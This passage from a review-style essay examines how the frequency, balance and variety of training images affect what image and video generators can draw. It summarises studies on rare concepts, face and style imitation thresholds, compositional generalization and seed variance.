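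*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) tests a change to the encoder of a robot world model. Encoders are usually trained only to preserve each frame, but this one was also trained to produce codes that are predictable over time. With the same training budget, errors were 15–24% lower on out-of-distribution scenes and long predictions. Better design can therefore reduce errors in unfamiliar conditions without new data, although the improvement was modest compared with the gain from 50 recordings on scenes new to Hansen and Wang's encoder.

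### Concept frequency in image models

For still images, the best-known result dates from 2024. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training collections, checking both the captions and the images. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models: ten versions of CLIP and 24 image generators. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of frequency:

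score ≈ a + b log₁₀ f

where f is the number of training images that show the concept and b is the gain from ten times as many. Raising the score by Δ therefore means multiplying f by 10^(Δ/b).

Suppose 100 images give a score of 40 and b is 10. Reaching 50 takes 900 more images, and each further 10-point gain takes ten times as many as the last: 9,000 to reach 60, 90,000 to reach 70 and 900,000 to reach 80.

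The number of images a developer must add depends on how they are collected. If the concept has 100 images in a collection of one billion, growing the whole collection in the same proportions until it has a million would require a collection of ten trillion images. Adding only the missing images would enlarge the collection by 0.1%, if that many exist. Bigger web collections probably contain concepts in similar proportions to smaller ones. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four of the collections, which range from 3 million to 400 million images, correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.97.

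The evidence is weaker for generators than for CLIP. The main results for generators use an aesthetic score, which measures how attractive a picture is rather than whether it shows the right thing. Udandarao and colleagues found similar trends for prompt matching and human ratings, but they compared common concepts with rare ones instead of adding data. Common concepts may have clearer captions or simpler shapes, which would help a model however often they appeared. For CLIP, the trend held after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data.

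The "Let It Wag!" test contains 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap narrowed for the more capable models. Three image generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, drew the wrong bird for "chuck-will's-widow" and failed to draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument.

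### How many pictures of a face or style

Verma and colleagues estimated the number of training images at which a model's ability to imitate a face or style jumps instead of rising gradually. They estimated one threshold for each of four groups of 400 people or artists. They used recognition networks to check the images because the person or style appeared in only about 60% of those whose captions named them, so counting captions would have inflated the numbers.

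| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

These thresholds agree fairly well with human judgment. When 15 people rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their ratings fell on the expected side of the threshold 82.5% of the time. An art expert's ratings of 20 artistic styles did so 95% of the time.

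Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on a collection more than twice as large, yet it needed more pictures of each person or style to learn it. Verma and colleagues suspect that its different text encoder is the reason. The larger collection may also have reduced each person's share of the training data.

The content of the pictures matters as well as their number. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them, and the model drew her badly. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians have about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which could explain the politicians' lower threshold. Verma and colleagues also assume that people are interchangeable, so the result for one person with 300 images would hold for anyone else with 300.

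A model can switch from wrong to right at a sharp threshold for each concept, while its average performance across many concepts rises smoothly with the logarithm of the number of images. Suppose the thresholds for different concepts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 100 to 100,000 images. A third of the concepts with 1,000 images would be above their thresholds, and two thirds of those with 10,000. Average performance would rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in that range.

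### More of the same against new combinations

*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) separates the amount of data from its proportions. The researchers took an image model that hadn't learned pianos or submarines and fine-tuned it on pictures of each, but never both together. They then asked it for both in one picture. They repeated the experiment with volcanoes and twins.

| Training pictures | Piano and submarine | Volcano and twins |
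|---|---|---|
| Small set, unequal numbers | 16% | 28% |
| Five times as many, same proportions | 20% | 20% |
| Equal numbers, fewer pictures in total | 56% | 64% |

The unequal sets had 100 piano pictures for every submarine picture in the first pair, and ten pictures of one concept for every picture of the other in the second. More data of the same kind made no clear difference. With 25 test captions per pair, the changes in the second row were one extra success and two extra failures. Using equal numbers of pictures for each concept helped much more, even though the balanced set for the first pair had only 300 pictures and the larger unequal set had about 15,000.

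None of these sets contained the requested combination, so balancing improved the result without adding examples of it. Two pairs are limited evidence for a general rule, but the result fits Hansen and Wang's finding that proportions matter among things already in the training data.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) fine-tuned the video model Wan 2.2 on up to 500,000 clips of generated puzzles, such as rotating a shape or guiding a dot through a maze to a key and then to a matching door. The researchers tested the model on new examples of the training tasks and on 50 tasks that weren't in the training set.

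| Training clips | Trained tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The first 200,000 clips greatly improved performance on new tasks, so the model learned something that transfers. The next 300,000 clips of the same kind added nothing. The researchers conclude that more clips of a fixed set of tasks won't close the gap, and they suspect limits in the architecture. But they trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have run out of capacity before the video model did. They also kept the range of tasks fixed, so the experiment can't show how well the model would have performed after training on 1,000 different tasks.

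In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the number of combinations used to train image classifiers. With ten colours and ten shapes, for instance, a classifier might train on each colour in only two shapes and each shape in only two colours, or 20 of the 100 possible combinations. More images of those 20 didn't help it recognise the other 80, but training on more colours, shapes and combinations did.

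They found that with enough variety, the classifier's embeddings became sums of separate parts, one for colour and one for shape. The embedding u of an unseen red square then follows from three familiar objects:

u(red square) = u(red circle) + u(blue square) − u(blue circle)

Uselis and colleagues prove that once embeddings have this structure, two combinations per colour and shape are enough to recognise all the rest. A generator might need more, because drawing a red square is harder than recognising one. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) finds that the frequency of individual objects in CLIP's training data predicts how well it handles combinations of them missing from that data, but this result also concerns recognition rather than generation.

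Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, studied diffusion models using artificial data built from nested rules. With a medium amount of data, the models produced samples that were coherent in their small parts but not overall, because larger structures take more examples to learn. In a picture, this might look like a convincing paw on an impossible animal. More data from the same source helped. Each random sample from such a source is likely to add some new combinations, so variety grows with quantity unless researchers control the two separately, as Uselis and colleagues did.

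### Rare subjects in newer image generators

Newer generators have trained on more data, but they still make mistakes on rare subjects. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 and Ideogram 2.0, on 300 cultural items from 64 countries. One item was banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. A prompt with only the name produced a bank, and adding "Ghana" produced a man. Adding "dumpling" produced a dumpling, but a Ghanaian reviewer thought it looked generic.

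The extra word changed the picture without any new training, much as a written warning helped Peddi and colleagues' video models continue an accident scene. But the word only indicated the category banku belongs to, not what banku looks like.

Rege and colleagues also compare pictures made from an item's name with pictures made from its category. Pierogi, which are common online, scored 0.83 for similarity to dumplings in general, while banku, another kind of dumpling, scored 0.49. This comparison detects a bank drawn in place of banku, but it would miss a generic dumpling, which would score well.

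*Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) gives a more favourable impression, showing FLUX.1 images of a boat trailer and an upside-down crashed car. But it presents only a few examples and no measurements, and FLUX.1 differs from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 in design as well as data. Neither study varied the training data, so they can't show how much of a newer model's success or failure comes from what its training data covers.

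### Whether new data also makes outputs more consistent

Nearly all of these studies measured error or quality, not how much outputs vary between seeds. Verma and colleagues report that average likeness varied little between their prompts, both for people with few training images and for people with many, but this doesn't show whether the wrong faces resembled one another.

According to Rege and colleagues, DALL-E 3 produced varied pictures of both diyas, the small oil lamps common in India, and the jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, but only the diyas were correct. In this example, variety alone wouldn't have shown which object the model could draw.

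Hansen and Wang report that seed variance on the 200 training tasks fell by 0.14 after balanced sampling, a sizeable change given that two other versions of their model averaged about 0.51. Extra training alone would account for an estimated 0.05 of the fall, by the same arithmetic as for the rollout gain. This supports the idea that better coverage makes a model more consistent, but only for scenes it had already trained on to some extent.

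Hansen and Wang (2026), in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, released one version of the model that had never trained on the ten unseen tasks and another that had. They don't report seed variance for those tasks, before or after adding the 50 recordings, but anyone with a suitable computer could measure it using the two versions. If the encoder replaces an unseen maze with a familiar one, outputs from different seeds might match closely even in the version that gets the walls wrong.
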